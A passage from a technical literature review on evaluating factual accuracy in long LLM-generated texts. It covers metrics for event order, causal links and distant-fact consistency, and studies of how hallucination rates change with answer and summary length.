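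DoveScore, their proposed repair, treats events separately from descriptive facts, such as Marco being Ortiz's brother, which have no place in a sequence. It first checks both kinds of fact against the source. A sorter, which is again a language model, then arranges the correct events in their order in the source and in their order in the text. The score is

DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

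S_E is the share of events that the source supports, and S_D is the share of descriptive facts that it supports. α is the share of all the facts that are events, and S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two sequences. The sorter has to recover the order of events that the text conveys, which may differ from the order of the sentences. Otherwise, a text would lose points for an accurate flashback.

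A Harwick text could contain the four events and two descriptive facts, that Deng was Ortiz's student and that Marco is Ortiz's brother, but place the hiring before the loss of the contract. Only the order of those last two events would be false. S_EO would be 5/6 and α would be 4/6, so the DoveScore would be 0.89, while FActScore would be 1. In a history with twenty events, the same error would reverse one of 190 pairs and lower S_EO by only about half a percentage point, whereas one ordinary false claim among twenty lowers the share of true claims by five points. The penalty for one reversed cause therefore shrinks even faster with length than the penalty for one false claim.

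With the same model, DoveScore's mean AUROC was almost 15 points higher than FActScore's but only one point higher than when the model read the whole text. At the extreme level, it was slightly lower than with whole-text reading. DoveScore's practical advantage is that it reports errors in events, descriptions and order separately. Zheng and colleagues think the sorter is the component that most needs research.

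*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more recent evidence for that view. It asked models to classify the time relations between events in narratives, such as before, during and overlapping. DeepSeek reached an F1 of 0.65 for one of the two plain before-and-after relations and 0.56 for the other. Its answers almost never contradicted each other, yet 24.7% of them were wrong. This task requires finer distinctions than DoveScore's, but the result shows that a model sorting events can produce a timeline that is coherent and false.

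### Causes that the text states

Some texts state a cause outright instead of only suggesting one through the order of events, and claim-by-claim scoring can lose that too. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both halves are true, and a decomposer drops the word "because" when it separates them. Chiang and Lee left this kind of error to later work.

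In *LOREFACT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often decomposers drop such words. They had GPT-4o write 1,080 long answers around statements with faulty causal, conditional, temporal or concessive ("although") links. Some statements joined true claims with a false link, and others also contained a false claim. Annotators labelled 5,706 links and found 4,429 of them false. Of the three existing evaluators tested, SAFE preserved 3.2% of the links, and VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT preserved about 1% each. The three evaluators gave the answers average scores of 89% to 93%.

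VeriScore's result is surprising because its designers keep some claims long to preserve their meaning. One test answer said that bats use echolocation mainly at night because it uses sound waves and echoes. VeriScore extracted one claim about how echolocation works and another about bats using it at night, and scored both as true.

The proposed fix, LoRe-Factcheck, checks the claims as usual and also uses GPT-4o to find sentences that contain a link between claims. For each of these sentences, five language models vote on whether the link holds, based on three search results. The sentence's score is the average of its claim score and its link score, so the sentence about bats scores 0.5. On the full set, LoRe-Factcheck recognised 80.5% of the links, and the average score of the answers fell to 59%.

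LoRe-Factcheck was better at finding links than at judging them. When it identified the type of link correctly, its verdict on whether the link held was right 73.7% of the time. Since 78% of the links in the benchmark were false, a checker that called every link false would do about as well. The drop in the average score shows that the method penalises links, but is much weaker evidence that it penalises the right ones.

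The answers were also unnatural, because the researchers had asked for faulty reasoning. The existing evaluators lost far fewer links on 50 real political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact than on these synthetic answers, but they still preserved only between 22% and 52%. LoRe-Factcheck recognised 94% of the links in the real statements.

Xie and colleagues report that their detector tends to miss links without a clear connecting word. It treated "Ocean acidification has accelerated coral bleaching; meanwhile, reef fish populations have declined" as two parallel observations, although the annotators saw a causal link. The false connection in the Harwick account has no connecting word and spans two sentences. LoRe-Factcheck splits text into sentences before it looks for links, so it would probably miss it.

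*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) matches events in the claim to events in the evidence, then checks whether the same relation, such as "causes" or "prevents", connects them in both. Evidence that the hiring followed the loss would not support "the hiring caused the loss", even though both events appear in it. As with LoRe-Factcheck, someone first has to put the causal link into words.

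### Facts that depend on distant facts

In a long text, the sentence that exposes an error may be far from the error. If a history of the laboratory mentions early on that Ortiz taught Deng, and many paragraphs later calls Deng the mentor who drew Ortiz into research, a checker that sees one claim at a time cannot detect the conflict.

*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark, LHD, and a detection method, HRKG-HD. For each of 300 entities, a model wrote an article of at least 512 tokens and then five more from the same prompt. Annotators marked the false sentences in the first article. HRKG-HD compares the first article with the other five to find those sentences, without using any outside evidence.

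The method turns each article into a graph. A language model extracts triples with qualifiers, the notation used for the Harwick account. Each fact is a node with lines to its subject, its object and each qualifier, whereas in an ordinary knowledge graph a fact is a line between two entities. "Deng became director of the Harwick Laboratory in 2003" becomes a node connected to Deng, the laboratory and 2003. Facts that share an entity or a qualifier are neighbours, even when they are far apart in the text. A graph network combines each node's numerical representation with those of its neighbours, so a fact's representation also reflects the facts around it.

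HRKG-HD next aligns facts across the articles. Two facts match if they have the same subject, similar relations and at least one type of qualifier in common, such as a date. The consistency score of a matched pair is

C = similarity of the objects + average similarity of the shared qualifiers

A language model checks unmatched facts separately. A sentence counts as a hallucination if its facts score below a threshold.

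To see where the method helps, Li and colleagues measured how many steps in the graph separate each false fact from the facts that bear on it. For each group, the table compares the method's F1 with that of the best other method and gives the share of LHD's errors in that group.

| Distance to related facts | HRKG-HD | Best other method | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps or more | 77.5 | 67.2 | 60% |
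| One or two steps | 67.1 | 65.8 | 28% |
| None (isolated error) | 62.0 | 62.0 | 12% |

The advantage is about ten points for errors that depend on distant facts and disappears for isolated errors, as expected from the design. Much of the benefit came from qualifiers. When Li and colleagues reduced the facts to flat triples, F1 for single sentences across the whole benchmark fell from 72.4 to 58.2.

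There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The distances come from the same kind of graph that the method uses, which may favour it. The network is also untrained, so it has not learned which relations matter, yet simplifying how it handles different relations lowered sentence-level F1 to 51.5. It is hard to see why untrained weights should make such a difference.

The share of errors that depend on distant facts varies heavily with the prompt. It was 60% in LHD, where the prompt included instructions to write events with several roles, causes and times attached to relations, and chains of reasoning across paragraphs. In a comparison set of similar length without these instructions, it was only 24%. LHD therefore shows how well detectors work on densely connected text, but its 60% is not an estimate for ordinary answers.

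### What the repairs catch

The table applies the four main repairs to the Harwick errors, following their published procedures. Nobody has run them on these examples.

| | D-FActScore | DoveScore | LoRe-Factcheck | HRKG-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged roles, wrong relation or misplaced qualifier | Yes, as a false claim | Yes, as a false claim | Yes, as a false claim | If the other answers disagree |
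| Merged identities | Yes | If the source covers only one of the two men | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| False connection | No | Yes, with a small penalty | If a word such as "because" states it | If the extractor records it |
| Extra work | Grouping claims and linking each group to a person | Sorting the events in the text and the source | A search and five verdicts for each link | Five more answers and six graphs |

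The first row assumes that the decomposer keeps both names and the date in the claim. Ordinary claim-by-claim checking is enough for these errors if the decomposer splits the text well and the verifier is good, and the first three repairs add nothing.

HRKG-HD has weaknesses that its results do not show. "Deng taught Ortiz" and "Ortiz taught Deng" have different subjects, so the alignment rule never compares them, and the separate check by a language model has to decide. That check also has to decide on "Marco is Ortiz's husband", because a fact without a qualifier cannot meet the rule's third condition. The rule handles a misplaced date better, provided that the representations of 1994 and 2003 differ enough to lower the score. The graph would probably merge the two Paul Dengs into one node because they share a name. Like other methods that compare repeated answers, HRKG-HD misses a mistake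 that appears in all of them.

D-FActScore, DoveScore and LoRe-Factcheck all start from a list of claims, so an evaluator could combine them. The combined method would need evidence sorted by person, a source that covers the whole sequence of events, and a search for each stated link. HRKG-HD needs no evidence, so it is useful where none exists, but Li and colleagues warn that it needs more memory and computation as the number of facts grows.

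Another option is to write down the important links before judging any answer. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of independent true-or-false checks cannot capture the quality of an answer. If an account of how an object reached its modern form gives the steps out of order, they count that as an error even if each step is correct. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses. For each question, a model drafted a list of what a good answer contains, including any order or relationship that matters, and people revised it. Fixed rules turn the list into simple checks, so a four-step process gets one check for each step and another for their order.

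GAMUT scores a group of equally important checks as

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C count the checks that the answer meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. Suppose the question is how the Harwick Laboratory came to hire Marco, and the list has the four events and their order. An answer with all four events but the last two exchanged meets four checks and contradicts one, so it scores (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 33%. If the judge treats the order as missing instead of contradicted, the score is 80%. Both penalties are larger than DoveScore's, because here the order of the whole process counts as one essential fact.

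The drawback is that people have to anticipate the links. Chen and colleagues found that a checklist of separate, individually required facts would be wrong for 98% of their questions. The most common reason was that a good answer had to name enough facts from an open-ended set, but no particular one. An ordered process mattered in 17% of the questions and an explicit relationship between entities in 6%. Even their richer list covers only what a good answer should contain, so it would not include a false connection that nobody expected a model to make.

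### Stronger evaluators

A capable model that reads the whole text might make these repairs unnecessary. The MontageLie results leave this open, because the strongest evaluators tested were GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind current models. Newer models would probably score higher, since mean AUROC within the Qwen3 family rose from 50.9 at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 at 32 billion.

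Other results suggest that order and cause remain difficult. In *LongNovel*, even GPT-5.2 usually failed to notice when events were in the wrong order, although it had the source. Xie and colleagues tried four other models in place of GPT-4o as their link detector, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the share of links found stayed between 75% and 81%. Current judges look more reliable in GAMUT, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 14 models in the same order, with scores within 1.8 points of each other. But most of the checks behind those scores concern single facts, so the judges may agree less about order and relationships.

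Some recent evidence also favours splitting. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests whether comments in peer reviews of scientific papers are accurate by breaking each comment into the premises it relies on and checking those against the paper. Four inexpensive models had an AUROC between 50 and 57 when they judged whole comments. When they judged the premises separately, they came within a point of GPT-5.5's score on whole comments. GPT-5.5 was no more accurate on the premises than one of the inexpensive models, and it cost 3.1 times as much to run on premises as on whole comments.

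Splitting these comments lost little that a strong model could use, and it made weak models useful. In MontageLie, however, splitting the text removed the only evidence of the error, probably because the material differs. A reviewer's comment usually fails because one of its premises is false, and checking that premise can reveal the error. MontageLie's stories contain no false events, so a developer who expects errors of that kind has to give the verifier the order of events as well as the claims.

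## Length and errors in answers written from memory

A longer answer usually contains more errors because it makes more claims, even if each claim is no more likely to be wrong. Suppose a 20-claim account of the Harwick Laboratory contains one false claim, an error rate of 5%. At the same rate, a 100-claim history would contain five errors. If the rate rose to 8%, it would contain eight, and only the additional three would reflect a loss of accuracy. The chance that an answer contains at least one error also rises with length when the error rate is constant, so studies of length have concentrated on the rate itself.

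### Early and late claims

The first evidence came from comparing the beginnings and ends of answers. In the FActScore study, Min and colleagues found that later facts were less accurate for all three systems, although the biographies averaged only 110 to 155 words. They suggested that this happens because biographies open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

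In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) examined biographies by six newer models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and again found the highest precision at the beginning. For two models from the company Mistral, however, the share of supported claims hardly changed, while the number of unsupported claims clearly rose towards the end. This can happen if the later parts of the text contain more claims, each about as reliable as those before.

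### Requested length and precision

Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the answer rather than comparing its earlier and later claims, which differ in subject as well as position. They had a 2024 version of GPT-4o write answers on 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and changed only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. Their evaluator, BAFE, counted a claim as wrong if neither Wikipedia nor a web search supported it.

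For biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many errors as a 100-word one, compared with five times as many if the error rate were constant. Slightly more than half of the increase therefore comes from the additional claims, and the rest from the higher error rate.

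Asking for a specific length can itself change what a model writes. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that requested about 180 words and a set structure cut the hallucination rates of two instruction-tuned models from 83.6% and 72.8% to 12.3% and 14.8%. Every prompt in the GPT-4o experiment specified a length, so the results are comparable with one another, but the rates may differ when a user doesn't specify one.

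### Error propagation

Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes of the decline, using the biographies. If errors lead to further errors, wrong claims should follow one another more often than chance would predict. To measure this, they wrote each answer as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for a wrong claim, and computed the autocorrelation

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

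where x_t is the value for claim *t*, x̄ is the answer's own error rate, and *k* is the distance between the two claims, called the lag. For neighbouring claims, at lag 1, the coefficient was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. At greater distances it was close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak and short-term. It is certainly short-term, but a correlation of 0.1 can mean a large difference in risk when errors are rare. If 9% of claims are wrong, that correlation implies that a claim is wrong about 18% of the time after an error and about 8% of the time after a correct claim. Some of the effect may come from the evaluator, because a decomposer that splits one false statement into two claims produces two errors in a row.

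A correlation also cannot show that one error caused the next, so the researchers had GPT-4o continue each biography twice, once from its original first sentence and once from a falsified version. In their example, the falsified sentence changes Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the factual precision of each part.

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
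|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false opening lowered the precision of the second sentence by half a point, but the precision of the later text as a whole rose slightly. The continuations contained fewer claims, 58.6 on average instead of 60.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the false opening changed the structure of the biography and left out some details, which could explain the small gain in precision.

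This is good evidence that a wrong detail at the start does not spoil a whole biography, but it is weaker evidence about false relations. Little in the rest of a biography depends on an exact birthday, and most claims in the falsified sentences were still true (their precision was 83%). If a biography began by falsely saying that Deng taught Ortiz, the model might go on to describe how he recruited her and supervised her thesis. The experiment did not test such errors separately.

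### The length of the preceding text

A model might also become less accurate because it has more text to take into account. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then a section of about 200 words on the person's career. They scored only the career section, whose subject and length stayed the same while the text before it grew.

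Its precision was 92.50% after an early-life section of about 100 words and 92.26% after one of about 400. When the opening section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly with its length, from 92.49% to 92.79%. The longer opening sections probably contained more errors in total, so these results are also evidence against errors accumulating from one section to the next.

Five hundred words is a short context, however. In one model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, the signals that bind details to the right entity weakened as filler text grew to 10,000 tokens. A similar problem could still occur near the end of a thirty-page report, even though precision is stable in a career section.

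### Exhausted knowledge

Zhao and colleagues favour "facts exhaustion" as the explanation. On this account, a model can fill a short answer with the facts it recalls most reliably, but a longer answer requires details it recalls less reliably. They tested this by keeping each answer at about 400 words and varying the number of topics it had to cover.

In the one-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about the person's career, each about 400 words long. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two answers that each covered both topics, with about 200 words per topic, once in each order. Both conditions therefore produced about 800 words, half on each topic. But the one-topic answers need twice as much material on each topic, because the two-topic answers can repeat the same well-known facts.

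Two-topic answers were more accurate for all three pairs of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. Since the answers were equally long, neither total length nor the amount of preceding text can explain the gain.

An earlier result with ChatGPT fits this explanation. Tu and colleagues turned the claims in biographies it had written into questions with proposed answers, and asked it whether each answer was true or false. When they added "none of the above" as a third option, ChatGPT stopped marking many of its true claims as true, more often when the claims came from late in the text. Its confidence in the later claims seems to have been lower even when they were correct.

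Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly observe what GPT-4o knows. Part of the decline in long answers could instead reflect a lack of evidence, because their evaluator, BAFE, counts a true claim as an error if it finds no support for it, and details that are hard for a model to recall are often hard to confirm as well. In *LLMpedia*, unsupported claims became much more common as the subjects became more obscure, while contradicted claims stayed rare. Counting contradicted and unsupported claims separately would help show how much of the decline is due to missing evidence.

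### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a wrong statement can strongly affect the text that follows. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a list of flights connected two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college.

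Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before writing any reasoning, and then justified their choice. When asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. When asked directly in a separate conversation, it correctly said that Hale had attended Bowdoin. The first answer is an entity-relationship error because the senator and the university are both real, but the link between them is false.

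When Zhang and colleagues presented the false justifications in new conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and greatly reduced those on the other two sets. About 95% of the wrong answers GPT-4 still gave contained a false claim that it could recognise when shown the claim separately.

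Zhang and colleagues designed the questions so that a wrong answer would need false support. A model that answers yes to the senator question then has to name a senator, whereas a wrong birthday needs no further claim to support it. This may be why the effect was so much stronger than in GPT-4o's biographies. Zhang and colleagues also expected snowballing in open-ended text, but did not test it there.

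### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues studied the same process in answers to obscure questions. They gave 200 SimpleQA questions to three instruction-tuned models, including one that reasons before answering. They kept 111 of the 600 answers, each of which stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced it with a different one and let the model continue.

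With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of failed claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. But a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both conditions, 39% contained a later error after the new wrong fact and 45% after the correct one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The continuations were about the same length in all conditions, at 28 or 29 words, so shorter text does not explain the improvement.

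When the researchers asked each question again on its own, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111 items. This suggests that the first error almost always came from a fact that the model lacked or could not recall. In the snowballing study, by contrast, GPT-4 often contradicted something it knew.

### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the fall from 92.5% to 48.1% probably comes from how Sadi and colleagues selected the answers, so it does not mean that the first error caused half of the later ones. They chose answers in which further claims built on a wrong fact, and nearly all of these answers contained a later error. New continuations would probably have a lower error rate, whatever fact they started from. Suppose a model makes a mistake in half of its continuations on such obscure subjects. If a researcher keeps only the continuations with mistakes and has the model write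 them again, the error rate will fall from 100% to about 50%.

This would also explain why a new wrong fact helped as much as the correct one. Sadi and colleagues did not include a control in which the model writes a new continuation from the original wrong fact. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model chooses the most likely token at each step, so a second attempt from the same text would largely have repeated the first. At a higher temperature, this control could show how much of the fall comes from selection and regeneration alone.

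Selection and regeneration may therefore explain much of why these results differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, who falsified the openings of biographies without first choosing those that went wrong. Other differences matter too. GPT-4o's original opening sentences were 97% accurate, so it probably knew enough about most of the people to continue correctly after a false detail. The SimpleQA experiment covered the few sentences after an error, where the autocorrelation also shows an effect, while the biography test averaged over a much longer text.

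Sadi and colleagues leave open whether changing the fact interrupted a series of claims that built on the original error. Together, the experiments suggest that a wrong fact can lead to more errors in the next few claims, particularly if those claims explain or elaborate on it. They provide little evidence that the error makes the rest of a long answer less accurate.

### A larger effect in open models

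Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives error propagation a larger role. This study, from July, covers 11 open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning turned off. Claude extracted the claims and judged them, using web search for two sets of prompts and a fixed collection of web pages for a third. The statistical model was

log-odds(supported) = β₀ + β₁ · position + u

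where position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and *u* adjusts for how difficult each answer's subject is. Errors became significantly more common towards the end in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and prompt set.

The table shows the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of questions on many subjects. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Error rate at the end |
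|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model made the fewest errors at both the start and the end of its answers. Chakrabarti nevertheless concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the relative rise in errors tends to grow with size. The largest model's relative rise is so large partly because its error rate started low. In percentage points, its rate rose by 17, compared with 23 for the model with 4 billion parameters. Still, the opening of a large model's answer can give readers too favourable an impression of the rest.

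Errors also became more common towards the end of answers about 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection based on real conversations with chatbots. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated error rate nearly doubled from start to end. The 48 subjects exclude those that models almost always got right or almost always got wrong, where position could make little difference. Excluding them makes an effect easier to detect, but the estimate is less representative of the whole collection.

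The study also found that errors tend to follow errors. In answers with both right and wrong claims, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters made a false or unsupported claim 50% of the time after another such claim, and 29% of the time after a supported one. The ratio of these rates was 1.71, compared with 1.08 for the smallest model. This is compatible with GPT-4o's autocorrelation of 0.1, which implies a ratio of about 2 because GPT-4o made fewer errors. Differences in difficulty may still inflate the ratios, since mostly wrong answers contain many more pairs of consecutive errors than mostly right ones.

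To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities, as it wrote, with those of a larger model from the same family. Where the two diverged strongly, the method made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the disagreement was unusually large or small. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The average disagreement stayed the same, which was meant to separate this effect from a gap in knowledge. But the larger model still determined which tokens became less likely, so it may have supplied knowledge that the smaller one lacked. The result shows that many later errors can be avoided, but it doesn't show that earlier errors caused them.

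### Reasoning, search and longer reports

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before their final answer, so an error can occur before the answer begins. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) measured accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. Attempts ended in a correct answer 41.4% of the time when the reasoning had no detected false facts, and 26.4% of the time when it contained a false fact. Difficult questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the study also compared different attempts at the same question. It concludes that false facts in the reasoning make a wrong answer more likely, though it tested only short answers.

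In conversations, a model can also repeat its earlier mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later ones. More reasoning effort did not consistently lower the hallucination rate. Models with stronger reasoning also tended to write longer, more detailed replies, so the total number of errors could rise even if the rate did not.

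Access to sources lowers the error rate, but later text may still contain more errors than earlier text. In the FActScore study, PerplexityAI, which searched the web, was also less accurate later in its biographies. When Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant passages from Wikipedia, both made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end. The researchers attribute this rise to error propagation but did not test that explanation directly. The same pattern could occur if a model used up the facts in the passages and went back to writing from memory.

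No published study seems to have repeated the GPT-4o length experiment with a current reasoning model, with web search, or with outputs of several thousand words. One likely reason is that checking takes so long. *DeepFact* (2026), which examines reports by AI research agents, found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that one difficult statement can take hours to verify. The four-point decline in biographies therefore comes from only one 2024 model writing at most about 500 words, and extending the trend to a 5,000-word report would be a guess.

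These studies also do not count false relations separately. Longer answers may well contain a larger share of them, because a short biography can keep to a person's nationality and profession, while a long one has to say who appointed whom and when. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word answer that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru served as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In a 200-word answer, it wrote that he rose to that post in 2009, which the researchers marked as incorrect. They present this as a speculative detail that the longer answer added, but the shorter answer had already mentioned the appointment. GPT-4o had attached a different date to the same fact, rather than running out of facts about Kakru's career.

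## Length and errors in summaries written from a source

The standard in this section is faithfulness to the source. A model writing a long biography of Lena Ortiz from memory may run out of things to recall, but a model summarising the Harwick Laboratory's official history has all the facts it needs in the text. If errors still become more common towards the end of long summaries, running out of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. A longer preceding text is not an obvious cause either, since Zhao and colleagues found that it did not change GPT-4o's precision.

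### The last fifth of a summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each model wrote short summaries of 100 to 200 words, and long ones for which the prompt allowed up to 30% of the article's length. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts, scored the claims in each part from 0 to 1 for agreement with the article, and computed

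sensitivity = 100 × (average score of the first four parts − score of the last part)

A positive sensitivity means that the end is less faithful than the rest.

For articles of 8,000 tokens, the main results give Llama-3.1-8B scores of 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 from the first part to the last, with a sensitivity of 10.8. An appendix to the same paper lists the same numbers under GPT-4o mini and gives Llama 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67, with a sensitivity of 9.0. At least one of the tables must be mislabelled. The last part scores lowest in both sets, but the first set starts to decline early, while the second stays roughly level until the last part.

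Mistral-7B's scores did not fall steadily. At the same article length they were 0.87, 0.83, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81, and its sensitivity was zero or negative for six of the eight article lengths. Llama's drop was fairly general. The researchers also gave Llama scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, and the last part of its summaries scored lowest, or tied for lowest, in 27 of the 32 combinations of document type and length.

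Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is more severe in long summaries. Averaging the appendix's figures over the eight article lengths supports this for only two of the four models:

| Model | Sensitivity, short summaries | Sensitivity, long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The labels on two sets of long-summary figures are doubtful, but the sets have nearly the same average, so swapping them would hardly change the table. A drop at the end appears even in summaries of a paragraph or two, which suggests that something about endings matters as well as length. The length of the source made little difference.

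The long summaries were also shorter than requested. For articles of 7,000 tokens, the prompt asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the four models' averages ranged from 751 to 925. The researchers left out summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which happened often at the greater lengths.

### How the scoring could lower the last part

The score of a claim *a* is its best match with any single passage of the source:

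score(a) = maxₘ Entail(a, dₘ)

Here dₘ is passage *m*, and Entail is an inference model's estimate of how well the passage supports the claim. Suppose one passage of the laboratory's history dates its founding to 1994, and another dates Deng's appointment to 2003. A summary might end, "Deng became director nine years after Ortiz founded the laboratory." The sentence is faithful, but no single passage supports it, so it may get a low score. If models tend to end summaries with sentences that combine earlier material, the last part will score lower even without errors.

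The same research group had already described this weakness in *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), which found that comparing claims with single sentences works poorly when the evidence is spread over several. Their checker could therefore extend a match to as many as three neighbouring sentences. Without this step, its balanced accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.3% on one set of news summaries and from 72.6% to 72.2% on another. The formula in the 2025 study has no such step, and even three neighbouring sentences would not connect facts from different pages.

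In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models summarise sets of two to ten news articles or conversations as bullet points. Accuracy rose over the first three points, because models often opened with a general remark, and then fell. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two points that stated a lesson or conclusion. An automatic judge compared each point with a list of expected ones. The researchers inspected more than 700 points by hand and found that most of those the judge had wrongly rejected merged two ideas.

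Many of the points it rightly rejected were too general, repetitive or off the requested topic, rather than false. For news articles, at most 9% of each model's faulty points contained fabrications, and 9–37% subtly misrepresented details. Later points were therefore less accurate because they were less useful, and only partly because they were less faithful to the source.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each sentence of Llama's long summaries with the source. Overall faithfulness by this measure was 79–87%, with no decline as the articles and summaries grew. They could have used GPT-4's scores for each of the five parts to check their result, but they didn't publish those scores separately. If GPT-4 found the last fifth as faithful as the others, single-passage matching would be the likely cause of the drop.

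This problem especially affects relations, because a source may introduce two people many pages apart and connect them only indirectly. The score then penalises true relations. It can also accept false ones, such as a claim that treats two people as one, because it uses the best match and so gives every claim many chances to succeed. The results therefore do not establish whether false relations become more common towards the end.

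### The usual shape of summaries

Writers usually put the most important facts first, so a summary might end with minor details that are harder to get right. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles about 2,000 tokens long with human-written ones. The human summaries' scores dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the last segment.

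This is reasonable evidence that summaries need not get worse at the end. Because the same scorer rated both kinds of summary, it also suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. But the human summaries in this collection are lists of highlights from news sites, and such lists seldom have a concluding sentence. A better comparison would use human summaries written as continuous prose, with an ending that sums up the text.

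### Attention to the model's own text

As a summary grows, a model has more of its own text to attend to and may rely less on the source. Yang and colleagues divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the other two. In Mistral, which did not show a steady fall, the weights for all three sentences were similar. They interpret the difference as attention shifting towards text the model has already written.

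The evidence is correlational, and the models differ in many ways besides attention. A concluding sentence would draw on the rest of the summary and would also tend to score low when matched against a single passage. Such sentences could therefore produce both the attention pattern and the low scores, without either causing the other.

Testing whether attention is the cause would require changing it and measuring whether faithfulness changes. *COMPASS* (2025) describes a method that could be used for this. At each step, the method measures how much the model relies on the source, estimates the risk of a hallucination, and raises the attention scores of the source's tokens if necessary. If this improved faithfulness much more in the last fifth of long summaries than in the other parts, the attention explanation would have causal support.

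### Running out of material

A summariser might run out of content it has picked out from the source, much as a model writing from memory runs out of things it can recall. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on models that describe images, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. Three models described 500 photographs, and objects that were not in the picture tended to appear late in the description.

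The researchers then cropped the photographs to about a third of their area. In another test, they included two sentences describing the image in the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in both tests, and earlier still when the researchers added more description. They argue that when a model has little left to describe, it adds objects that would fit the scene. The position of errors therefore depends on the context as well as on length.

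This explanation is harder to apply to documents. Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token articles averaged 834 words, while the articles had roughly 5,000, so Llama could have run out of material only if it had drawn on only a small part of the article. In addition, the image study counted objects, not relations between them, and its models are old.

### Earlier errors

The evidence that one unfaithful sentence leads to another is mixed. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) estimated how likely a sentence is to be unfaithful after a faithful sentence and after an unfaithful one, and found no clear difference. The result was similar for sentences two, three or four apart.

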